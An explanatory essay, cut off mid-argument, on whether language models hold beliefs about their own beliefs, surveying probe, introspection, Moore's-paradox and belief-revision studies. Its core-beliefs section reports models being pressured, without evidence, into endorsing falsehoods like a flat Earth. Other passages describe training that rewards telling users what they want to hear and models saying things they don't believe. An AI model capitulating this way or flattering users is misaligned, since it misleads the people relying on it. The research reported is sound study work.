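# Do language models have beliefs about their own beliefs? What tests of belief revision can show

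## What is a second-order belief, and what would count as one in a language model?

A second-order belief is a belief about one's own beliefs. Someone who believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia has a first-order belief, a belief about the world. If they also believe that they hold this belief, or that they hold it only weakly, those beliefs are second-order. People often act on second-order beliefs, for instance when they look up a fact because they don't trust their memory of it.

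Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They readily write sentences like "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra", which sound like expressions of second-order belief. But they learned from text in which people talk that way all the time, so the sentences alone are weak evidence. Another place to look is belief revision, the change in a belief when new information comes in. A model that keeps track of what it believed, and how firmly, might respond to a challenge differently from a model that simply works through the question again. (Philosophers disagree about whether changing one's mind requires any such tracking.)

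### One question about Australia

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) summarises the most common philosophical account, on which a belief is an attitude towards the truth of a proposition, such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The attitude can be all or nothing, or it can come in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody who half remembers that the capital isn't the biggest city might have a credence of 0.7 in Canberra, 0.2 in Melbourne and 0.1 in Sydney.

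All of that is first-order, including the numbers. A second-order belief is about the believer's own beliefs, for example "my credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is at least 0.6", and a person can have a credence in that belief too. The easiest way to tell the orders apart is to ask what would make the belief false. If Australia moved its government to Melbourne, the belief that Canberra is the capital would become false, but the belief about one's credence could still be true. Conversely, someone who correctly believes that Canberra is the capital may be wrong about how confident they are, for example if they think they are nearly certain but turn down a bet that anyone nearly certain would accept.

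Whether language models have even first-order beliefs is a separate question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that highly capable models "are usefully described as holding beliefs". For now, "belief" need only mean that this description is useful.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

In psychology and in much of the research on language models, "second-order" refers to one person's belief about what another person believes, rather than a belief about one's own beliefs. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015), in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*, retell the story from the original second-order false-belief task. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and go their separate ways. Later somebody tells each of them that the truck has gone to the church, but neither knows that the other has heard. The test question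 is where John thinks Mary thinks the truck is. The right answer is the park, and children typically start to get it right between five and seven.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a new, harder set of such questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol answered 62.0% of the second-order ones correctly, and the average over four models was 44.6%. The paper also reports that many items in older question sets are second-order only in their wording. In one set, ToMi, only 36.2% of the second-order questions had a different event behind each layer of belief. In the rest, a single event determines both layers, as when both characters watch a cake go into a cupboard together, so a model can answer without tracking the two characters' beliefs separately. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), a study of the internal workings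 of models, likewise uses "second-order belief" for beliefs that a model attributes to other agents. None of this work measures whether a model has beliefs about its own beliefs.

Attributing beliefs to others and to oneself can involve the same reasoning. In another false-belief task, a child sees a closed tube of Smarties, expects sweets, and finds pencils. The experimenter can then ask what a newcomer will think is in the tube, or what the child thought before opening it. Blackburn and colleagues report that the two questions have the same logical structure. So a child can answer correctly about its own past belief by reasoning that anybody would expect sweets in a Smarties tube, without recalling anything. A language model could answer questions about its own earlier answers in the same way.

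### What a model has to go on

A language model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To get the probabilities, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every position in the text. Its weights are the fixed numbers that govern this computation, and they store what the model learned in training.

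The model's only record of a conversation, then, is the text in its context and the activations it computes from that text. Because the computation depends only on the preceding tokens, an answer that a researcher pastes into the context produces exactly the same internal state as the same answer generated by the model, which has no separate memory of having said it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) rely on this in their experiments in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*

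A fresh context has no trace of earlier answers at all. Ask a model for the capital of Australia, open a new conversation and ask again, and it will probably give the same answer, because the weights are the same. It has not remembered the first one. If the user asks in the new conversation "how sure were you last time?", the model can at best work out how sure it would be now. (Products with a "memory" feature get around this by copying notes from old conversations into the new context, where they are text like any other.)

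### Why a probability of 0.9 is not a belief about a belief

Suppose a model answering the question about Australia gives "Canberra" a token probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06. Researchers often take the token probability as a measure of the model's credence, but it's an imperfect one. If the question were "Name a city in Australia", the model might give "Canberra" only 0.1 even with no doubt that Canberra is an Australian city, because the rest of the probability would go to other good answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) classifies this spread as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question and which further learning would not remove. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) adds that token probabilities partly reflect fluency, meaning how natural the wording is to the model.

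With those complications set aside, 0.9 is a first-order credence. It measures how strongly the model favours Canberra, and the model can have that preference without representing its strength. A researcher who reads the number off the output forms a belief about the model's credence, but that belief is the researcher's. Some philosophers deny that credence is the strength of an attitude, and hold that a high credence in rain is an outright belief that rain is very probable. Even on their view, the model's credence is first-order, because a belief about the probability of rain, or of Canberra being the right answer, is not a belief about the believer.

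The word "confidence" can refer to a first-order state or to something closer to a second-order one. The textbook chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives "degree of confidence" as another name for credence, so confidence that Canberra is Australia's capital is first-order. Kumaran and colleagues define confidence as a model's estimate that its answer is correct, which sounds more like a judgement about itself. Researchers also measure confidence in different ways. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) separates token confidence, which researchers calculate from the probabilities, from verbalized confidence, which the model states in words or numbers. In tests on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on token probability together explained only 10.0% of the variance in the model's stated confidence.

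Even a model's estimate that its own answer is correct may be a first-order belief. The answer "Canberra" is correct exactly when Canberra is the capital of Australia, so the estimate may be about Australia rather than about what the model believes. The model could produce it by judging how well the question and answer in its context fit together, and it could judge someone else's answer in the same way.

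Well-placed confidence isn't enough to show a second-order belief either. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains that psychologists use "type 2 sensitivity" to mean how well a subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and "type 1 sensitivity" to mean skill at the task itself. A bare token probability can do well on the type 2 measure. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* defines metacognitive monitoring, the tracking of one's own thinking, as the ability of an internal signal to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, "without requiring a distinct second-order system". That ability is sensible to measure, but by this definition the 0.9 would already count as self-monitoring.

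### A working standard

From here on, a model has a second-order representation of one of its beliefs if it has some further state that meets four conditions:

- it is distinct from the first-order belief;
- it varies with the first-order belief;
- it can be wrong about the first-order belief;
- the model uses it in what it does next.

This definition is a stipulation that nobody in the literature has adopted in this form. It draws on *Can LLMs Introspect?* by Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), who argue that introspection in the strong sense requires states that are about other states of the model. They point out that one state can correlate with another without being about it. Language models compute over their own activations at every step, including when they classify a film review as positive, and nobody considers such classification introspection.

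Suppose a model's credence that Canberra is the capital of Australia is 0.9, and researchers find a state S in its activations that seems to register "firmly held". If S were just the 0.9 under another description, every system with a credence would automatically have a second-order representation, which is why the standard requires S to be distinct from the credence. S would also fall short if it registered "firmly held" whatever the credence, because it would then be no better than a verbal habit.

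Possible error is the most demanding condition. Suppose a misleading web page in the context lowers the credence to 0.5, but S still registers "firmly held", so the model doesn't check its answer. The model is then acting on a mistake about itself. Without cases like this, it would make no sense to say that S is about the belief. The condition of use matters because researchers can often find information in activations that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on. Kumaran and colleagues could decode both the correctness of answers and the stated confidence at positions in the text where interfering with the activations didn't change what the model reported.

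A state could meet these conditions without being about a belief. People often get a country's capital wrong when it isn't the biggest city, and a model may have a state that registers "this is a tricky question". That state is distinct from the credence in Canberra, varies with credence from one question to the next, and could well make the model hedge, but it is about the question. To count, S has to follow the belief even when the belief doesn't match its usual cues, for instance on an easy question where this particular model happens to be unsure. Singh and colleagues list that kind of separation among the things that would strengthen a case, while granting that the evidence would stay open to challenge. A first-order explanation uses only the model's states about the world and the question, such as the one about trickiness. As long as such an explanation fits the behaviour, we don't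 need S to explain it.

It is much easier for a model's behaviour to be sensitive to its beliefs than for the model to have beliefs about them. If low credence directly causes a model to say "I think" and high credence directly causes it to answer without hedging, the belief affects the behaviour, but no intermediate state could be right or wrong about the belief. In Singh and colleagues' comparison from programming, an ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. To meet the working standard, a model needs something like those descriptions.

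A stricter standard would also require the model to have the concept of belief and to understand that beliefs belong to someone and can be false. *AI Awareness* (2025) mentions scholars who hold that genuine metacognition depends on linguistic structures for attributing mental states to oneself. The working standard does not require this concept. A model might track quite accurately how firmly it believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia without a general grasp of what beliefs are. It could also pass the usual tests of that grasp, such as the ice-cream truck story, without keeping track of its own beliefs. Anyone who thinks that a second-order belief requires the concept can treat a second-order representation as a step toward a second-order belief.

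### Privileged access

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while others have to go by their faces and what they say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce privileged access. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, the term covers two ideas: that knowledge of one's own mind is especially secure, and that one sometimes gets it by a method nobody else can use. The second idea is the one that matters for language models. A model has privileged access to a fact about its own states if it has information about them that an outside observer could not get from the model's inputs and outputs.

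In the opposite case, a model works out how sure it was by reading its own words. Suppose it writes "Canberra, though it's easy to mix up with Sydney", and a user asks how sure it was. The model can answer "not completely" by rereading that line, and the user could reach the same answer the same way.

Experiments with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model's tokens are picked, show how easily introspection can be confused with inference from text. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), using a deliberately undemanding definition of introspection in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, found that a model correctly identified its temperature after writing a sentence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, found that models were no better at identifying their own temperature than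 that of other models. As Aoki and colleagues recount, models generally reported a high temperature after being told to write a "crazy" sentence and a low one after being told to write a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting, because they were judging the style of the text. To avoid the same problem in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey planted concepts in a model's activations and counted a detection only if it came before the model had mentioned the concept.

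Whether a model has an advantage over an outside observer depends a good deal on how many outputs the observer may collect. Someone who asks a model the question about Australia in a hundred fresh contexts and gets "Canberra" ninety times has recovered the credence of 0.9 from outputs alone. Song and colleagues therefore require the model's own method to be more reliable than any method a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. A hundred runs take far more computation than one, so the model might still have an advantage by their measure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models ever have such an advantage as mixed.

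Privileged access and second-order representation can also occur separately. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict its own behaviour. It did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour, which suggests that it had access to something the records lacked. Singh and colleagues reply that the model could have internally computed the response it would give and based its prediction on that. This would be privileged access without second-order representation. Conversely, a model might read its own remark about Sydney, form a state that represents "my belief about Canberra is shaky", and act on it. It would then meet the working standard without privileged access, much as people sometimes learn from an old diary what they used to think. But nobody could tell that the model had formed such a state, because the remark is in the context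 and can by itself account for whatever the model does next.

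## Do language models have beliefs, and do their reports reveal them?

If a model has no belief about the capital of Australia, it can't be right about how firmly it holds that belief. It could still mistakenly think it has one, like someone who thinks they have an opinion on a film they have completely forgotten. So we need to ask whether models have first-order beliefs before we ask whether they are right about them. Philosophers who have taken up this first question disagree mainly about whether to look for beliefs inside the model or in its behavior.

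### Looking inside

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, for practical reasons. You can find out what a person believes by offering them bets and paying out on the results, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could. Researchers can, however, read and alter every one of a model's activations, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask whether a model internally tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. Researchers usually search for such a tag with a probe, a small separate program trained to read some property off the activations.

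Their criteria for calling a tag a belief are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a tag can meet each to varying degrees.

Accuracy means that the tags should mostly be right on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France. We attribute beliefs partly to explain why the model succeeds at things, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't explain that. But accuracy alone can't show that the tags track truth, because well-known facts also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, the same two philosophers re-tested a kind of probe that had sorted true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, so it had not been tracking truth.

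Coherence means that a model's tags should be consistent with one another. A model that tags "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the model should tag exactly one of those claims as true. But tags for properties other than truth can also be coherent. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a tag for "most Westerners believe this" could pass the same test.

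Uniformity means that the same method of reading the tag should work for cities, numbers and plants alike. This matters mostly to researchers, who couldn't use the tag to learn what the model believes about a new subject if it worked differently for each one. In one study, the direction in the activations that marked truth differed between plain and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

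Use means the model draws on the tag when it produces text. Suppose researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then advises someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper. That would be evidence that it had been using the belief about umbrellas.

All of this concerns first-order belief. A model's internal tag marking "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true is about Canberra, and a second-order belief would need something further that was about the tag. The criteria also apply only to a model's beliefs at a single moment. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how those beliefs should relate to its beliefs at other times, because philosophers agree much less about such requirements and the measuring techniques are new. They also allow that perhaps no model meets the four criteria, in which case they doubt that talking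 about models' beliefs would be very useful.

### Looking at dispositions

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, holds that anyone with the right pattern of dispositions has a belief, whatever their brain is like. In his example, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so if asked, refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them, and think a little less of a friend who wears them. One objection is that a scientific account of belief should describe the underlying machinery. He replies that we don't treat personality traits that way. It would be interesting to learn how the brain produces extraversion, but an alien with a different brain and all the same tendencies would still be an extravert.

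Feelings and other conscious experiences are part of the pattern on his view, so a system with no experiences at all could at best be a borderline believer. Since nobody is likely to settle soon whether AI systems are conscious, he proposes a substitute, written "belief*" with an asterisk, that leaves experience out. A language model has the belief* that Canberra is the capital of Australia if:

- it consistently says so when asked;
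- it often says so when the point bears on something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies it, or claims not to know;
- it draws the obvious conclusions from it when they matter;
- all of this stays fairly stable unless evidence to the contrary turns up.

When Schwitzgebel tried this in March 2025, the models did badly. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In a single reply, it said iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, listed the elements in their correct order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. He concluded that such models didn't in general have beliefs*, although they were already very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

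A dispositionalist would presumably treat second-order belief the same way, as a further pattern, such as hedging about Canberra, looking it up and declining to bet on it. We wouldn't need to find a separate state in the activations. But it would still be hard to tell the two orders of belief apart, because someone who is merely unsure about Canberra is also likely to do all of those things.

### Is a text predictor the wrong kind of thing?

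The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model has no real knowledge, because it only ever predicts how a sequence continues. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and as a by-product humans came to track the truth about at least some things. Likewise, keeping track of the facts may be a good way to predict the text of a physics textbook.

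Whether models do represent facts along the way is something one can check. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, go through five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and come out of some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. Their running example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello ("F5 D6 C3…") without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. A probe could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations so as to change a square, the predicted moves changed accordingly. (Others have since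 argued that the model gets from board to move by thousands of narrow rules, which makes it look less like reasoning.)

On most theories, a belief must combine with desires to produce action, as well as represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models meet this second condition, and they call the question open. AI agents that write software do seem to have goals and plans, because they break a task into parts, run tests and try again when something fails. But the goals come from the user's prompt, the agent starts each session afresh, and its training may have left it with a mix of competing tendencies.

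The objection they take most seriously, which they also credit to Shanahan and colleagues, is that models are unstable. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave quite differently, so it is hard to see its behaviour as the pursuit of one goal in the light of one set of beliefs. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so that the one playing chess with you today has no interest in the poem another wrote yesterday. Or there may be a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the answers shift because the model says things it doesn't believe. The second reply allows the model to have stable beliefs, but it makes the model's reports worthless as evidence of what those beliefs are.

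Another sceptical argument concerns belief revision. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that if you can't change an attitude in response to strong evidence, it isn't a belief. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so one might conclude that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models plainly adapt to new information within a conversation. On their reading, what the weights store might fail Helton's test while the states that arise in a conversation pass it.

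### One number behind sixteen answers

The complaint about instability implies that knowing some of a model's answers shouldn't help much in predicting the others. In a September 2026 study, Smolin and Wilder tested how far this is true by giving nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, each case was a patient's profile, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was the transcript of a game of Werewolf, where players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, each case described a survey experiment, and the unknown was which of two groups would score higher.

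For every case, Smolin and Wilder asked the model sixteen questions. In three, the model had to judge a probability, once as a number and twice by choosing among five options. The other thirteen required a yes-or-no decision. One of these was whether to screen the patient (or vote out the player, and so on). The remaining twelve put the same choice in three ways: screen if the probability of disease is at least a given threshold; screen, given that missing a case costs a given number of times as much as a false alarm; or accept a bet that pays a given number of points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Smolin and Wilder matched the numbers across the three versions. A bet that pays $r$ points is worth taking when the probability is at least $1/(r+1)$, so a payoff of 2 points corresponds to a threshold of 33.3% and a payoff of 19 points to one of 5%.

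Their hypothesis was that a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, lies behind all sixteen answers to a case. They assumed that the probability a model states varies around $z$, and that the chance of a "yes" to decision $j$ follows

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}_j \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The two constants are specific to the question. Together they fix a tipping point, the value of $z$ at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ determines how sharply the answer switches there. Suppose the tipping point for screening is 0.1. With $\beta_j = 1$, a model whose $z$ is 0.3 recommends screening about 79% of the time. With $\beta_j = 3$ it does so about 98% of the time. Because $\beta_j$ has to be positive, a stronger belief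 that the patient is ill can never make screening less likely. This restriction matters, since with a flexible enough formula one number could encode any behaviour at all.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. On each test case they worked out $z$ from the three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order (0.5 is chance). For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. The nine models ranged from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra and included DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and Llama 3.1 70B.

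Smolin and Wilder could also predict the best models' decisions in situations left out of the estimates, whether they left out one of the three ways of putting the choice, one of the three areas, or both. Their accuracy was close to perfect on a measure similar to concordance. Weaker models often required more certainty when the choice was presented as a bet rather than a threshold, a difference that largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra.

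This is good evidence against the strong version of the instability objection, at least for one-off decisions, but weaker evidence for belief in any demanding sense. A spreadsheet that added up a patient's risk factors and compared the total with a threshold would do very well on the kidney cases, but few people would say it believes anything. Goldstein and Levinstein face a similar worry about robot vacuum cleaners, which meet some of their conditions for representation. They reply that language models meet these conditions to a much higher degree. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

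The experiment doesn't require the model to have a second-order belief, either. The number $z$ is a credence about the patient, and a model can act on it without representing it. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers, which predicted no better than one. But a state that recorded, for example, how easily new evidence would shift the model's view of the patient wouldn't affect a single decision about screening. These questions couldn't have detected such a state, so the result isn't evidence that the model has no second-order state.

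They also examined whether the belief $z$ belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. So two copies of a model can arrive at different beliefs about the same patient, which fits the suggestion that beliefs belong partly to the conversation. In tests of belief revision, "what the model believed before" therefore has to refer to a particular run.

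### Arguing a model out of a round Earth

Schwitzgebel's last condition was that a belief doesn't change unless evidence against it turns up. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) severely tested this condition. It defines a core belief as one that so many others depend on that giving it up would force revisions everywhere. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is a clear case, since all counting and measuring relies on it. Certainty alone doesn't make a belief core. For example, we are all sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain, but fewer of our other beliefs depend on it.

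Each of their conversations opened with a falsehood: the Earth is flat, the Moon landing was fake, evolution is false, Barcelona is the capital of Spain, or 2 + 2 = 5. After the model rejected it, the researchers pressed the model to give way. They argued that it only repeats its training data and so knows nothing, appealed to friendship and trust, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing ("concede, equalize, exit"). They never offered evidence about the claims themselves. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement, but not if it only said it wasn't certain while still affirming the truth.

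In the first round, in October 2025, all eight models conceded, usually within three to eight turns. They included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment on eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Appeals to friendship did not sway some of these models, which would let the conversation fail rather than agree. They still conceded eventually, in response to the argument that a system trained on data cannot check its own reasoning or, in the most resistant cases, to a running commentary on their debating tactics.

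The researchers ran each model five times on each claim and counted a single failure as giving way, so the result shows that every model can give way but not how often it does. They didn't put people through the same conversations. Some of the responses they recorded may also not reflect a change of belief. One of the standard prompts contains the instruction "No caveats" and a request to state the falsehood plainly as "our shared ground", so a model that replies "The Earth is flat" may simply be following instructions. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they acknowledge that they can't detect unlabelled pretence.

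Perhaps more telling, no model that gave way kept the belief while admitting that it had no answer, according to Sokol and colleagues. A person who can't find the flaw in Zeno's argument that an arrow never moves still believes that arrows move. The models held out until they ran out of rebuttals, then withdrew the belief. The arguments that worked best on the newer models were about the model rather than the Earth. The user argued that if the model's data is wrong, the model is wrong too and has no way to tell. This is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable one's own judgement is. But it applies equally to everything the model has learned, so it gives no special reason to drop the belief that the Earth is round. A model that drops it may have formed a low opinion of its own reliability, or it may have followed the user's argument to the end, as it would have followed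 an argument about somebody else.

Smolin and Wilder's results don't conflict with this. A model can give highly coherent answers across sixteen separate questions and still be easily persuaded to change them in a long conversation. Many people hold views about the stock market in the same way. Together, the two studies suggest that recent models have something that works like a belief when nobody is challenging it, and that how firmly they hold it is a separate matter.

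### Why not simply ask?

In one sense, asking a model what it believes works well. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based on all of a model's other answers with predictions based on just one, its stated probability of a fact such as the patient having kidney disease or the player being the werewolf. For the best models, the single answer gave over 90% of the full set's improvement over chance. For weak models, it was a significantly worse guide.

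But the question was about the patient. Someone who answers "about 30%" expresses a belief without describing it, and needs to think only about the patient's kidneys. "How sure are you?" asks for a description of the believer, and answering the first kind of question well doesn't guarantee answering the second well. It also isn't clear how much the stated probability reveals about the particular model. If GPT-5.6 Terra's probability for a patient predicted GLM-5's decisions as well as GLM-5's own probability did, the number would mostly reflect the patient. Smolin and Wilder compared each model's probabilities only with its own decisions, so their results don't rule this out.

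Asking a model about its own beliefs runs into a problem with how models learn to talk. In the first phase of training, a model predicts the next word in a piece of human writing, and the training adjusts its weights to make the actual next word more probable. Suppose a forum post says "I'm fairly sure it's Canberra, but check." The writer's state of mind makes "fairly sure" the right continuation. Even if the model had no doubt about Canberra, the training would still push it to predict "fairly sure". The model learns from cues like the topic and the tone of the thread when people say such things, and nothing in this training compares the words with the model's own credence.

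In the next phase, people, or models standing in for them, rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the effect as getting better at telling users what they want to hear. Raters see the model's words but not its activations, so they can reward a modest or frank tone but can't check whether a remark such as "I wasn't certain at first" is true of the model. A developer could train a model to say fluently that it has no beliefs, or that it has many, regardless of whether it has any.

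Raters can often check the answer itself, though, and if they mark down confident mistakes, training will push models to say "I'm sure" more often when they are right. A model could do this by consulting its own credence, or by learning which kinds of question people tend to get wrong, which requires only first-order beliefs. Both methods would earn the same ratings, so training wouldn't favour the first. All this shows that models would talk much as they do now even if they lacked access to their beliefs, but it doesn't prove that they lack it.

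### It is raining, but I don't believe that

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore discussed the oddity of sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Such a sentence can be true, because it often rains without my believing it, but nobody can sensibly say it about themselves in the present tense. The usual explanation is that by asserting that it's raining you present yourself as believing it, and then you deny the belief.

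The paradox involves both first-order and second-order belief, so it looks like a promising test. If a model asserts something and, when asked, says it doesn't believe it, at least one of the two statements can't be taken at face value.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, were the first to test Moore's paradox on language models. They used eleven open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They told each model that someone named Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether what she said made sense. The statements came from 200 propositions, each in three versions: Moore's sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a harmless one ("…but that's okay") and a flat contradiction ("…but it isn't"). Overall, the models accepted the harmless version most, then Moore's sentence, then the contradiction.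 People rank them in the same order.

The models might be remembering a famous example, so the researchers changed the wording, and the judgements mostly stayed the same. They also changed the situation. If Robin is reading "The side gate is closed" off a worksheet in class and then adds "but I don't believe that", the sentence no longer sounds odd, because she isn't asserting the first half. When Robin was reading aloud, the models' acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points if they reasoned before answering and by 40 if they didn't. Acceptance of the harmless sentence rose by 6 and 15 points respectively. For a Moorean sentence that Robin wasn't reading out ("It's my turn, but I don't believe that"), acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without.

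The models look competent up to this point. The next experiment tested whether their answers came from reasoning about what Robin believes. The researchers described twelve situations, including one in which Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't shake the feeling that it isn't. Each model rated how likely Robin would be to say various things in each situation. Separately, it rated how likely each situation was, given what she had said. If the second set of ratings were based on the first, a model would never attribute a sentence to a situation in which it had judged that Robin wouldn't say it.

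Most models did this. In the skywalk case, the Gemma models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and all but the smallest Qwen model answered that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, and wouldn't say "It's safe, but I don't believe that." But when given that sentence, they answered that the skywalk case was a likely source of it. Without reasoning, models accepted as listeners an average of 2% to 34% of the situations they had ruled out for Robin as a speaker, depending on the model family. With reasoning, the average rose to between 27% and 58%. Only four of the twenty-four combinations of model and reasoning setting were consistent throughout.

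The models' written reasoning suggests why. In 70% of the reasoning traces produced without context, the models rejected the sentence by citing the paradox or the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their traces. Claude Haiku 5.5 also brought up the rule every time in the skywalk case, where the sentence makes sense, and rejected the sentence because of it about half the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer. But their conclusion that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences illustrates how fluency about belief can come from reading about it.

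The experiment doesn't test whether a model's own assertions fit the beliefs it ascribes to itself, because every question was about Robin. A follow-up could ask a model whether Canberra is the capital of Australia and, in a fresh context, whether it believes that Canberra is the capital. Agreement between the answers would prove little, because a model could treat the second question as a roundabout way of asking the first, and its answers would then always match without its representing any belief. A mismatch would be more interesting, and the core-beliefs conversations contain something close to one. In one of their standard challenges, Sokol and colleagues accuse the model of saying "I do not know that *BELIEF* is true" while treating it as settled in practice. If models do talk like that, they come close to asserting "p, but I don't know that p", a variant of Moore's sentence. It seems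 more likely that they have picked up a modest way of talking about themselves than that they have discovered a real gap in their knowledge.

### Can a model predict itself?

A better check on self-reports is to compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions from the same records. If the first model does no better, its predictions give no evidence of inside information. Two studies already mentioned give the clearest results on either side. The model that Binder, Chua and colleagues trained in 2024 had an advantage in predicting itself, while the models that Song, Lederman and colleagues asked about sampling temperature in 2025 had none.

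Neither result settles much about beliefs. The software applies temperature after the model has done its computing, so temperature isn't one of the model's states in the way a credence is. A model might fail to detect it and still have access to its beliefs. Conversely, a model might predict its own answers without such access, because, as Singh and colleagues objected, it can simply work out its answer and report that as the prediction. This would be harder if the model had to say how much contrary evidence would change its answer, because answering the question again wouldn't settle that. But the model could still imagine the evidence and see what it would say, which is one reason some researchers now watch how models revise their answers instead of asking models about themselves.

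## Does changing one's mind require a belief about what one believes?

How somebody revises a belief can tell us about their second-order beliefs only if they need some in order to revise it. Several philosophers have argued that nobody can rationally revise their beliefs without the ability to form true second-order beliefs about them. On this view, you must be able to think "I believe the meeting is at three" when you check your calendar, but you don't have to think it every time. The thesis doesn't cover changes of belief that happen without reasoning, such as when you once knew that the Thirty Years' War ended in 1648 and now misremember it as 1649.

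The thesis that changing one's mind requires a belief about what one believes can seem obvious, but it needs an argument. To adjust your spending to your income, you have to know both, so presumably you have to know what your beliefs are to adjust them to your evidence. But Fricke (2018), in *Reasoning and Self-Knowledge*, points out that we regulate many things in ourselves without being aware of them, such as our pulse and blood sugar. We might regulate our beliefs in the same way.

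### Shoemaker's self-blind man

Sydney Shoemaker gave the best-known argument in 1988. He was attacking the idea that we know our own minds through an inner sense, much as we know our surroundings through sight and hearing. If we did, someone could lack that sense, as a blind person lacks sight. Byrne and Paul (2015), in *Shoemaker on self-blindness*, describe such a self-blind person as no less intelligent or rational than anyone else, and as understanding what a belief is. But he can find out what he believes only as other people could, for example by watching what he does. Shoemaker tried to show that no such person is possible.

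MIT's *Rationalism* (2015), a handout from a philosophy seminar, breaks his argument from revision into two premises and a conclusion:

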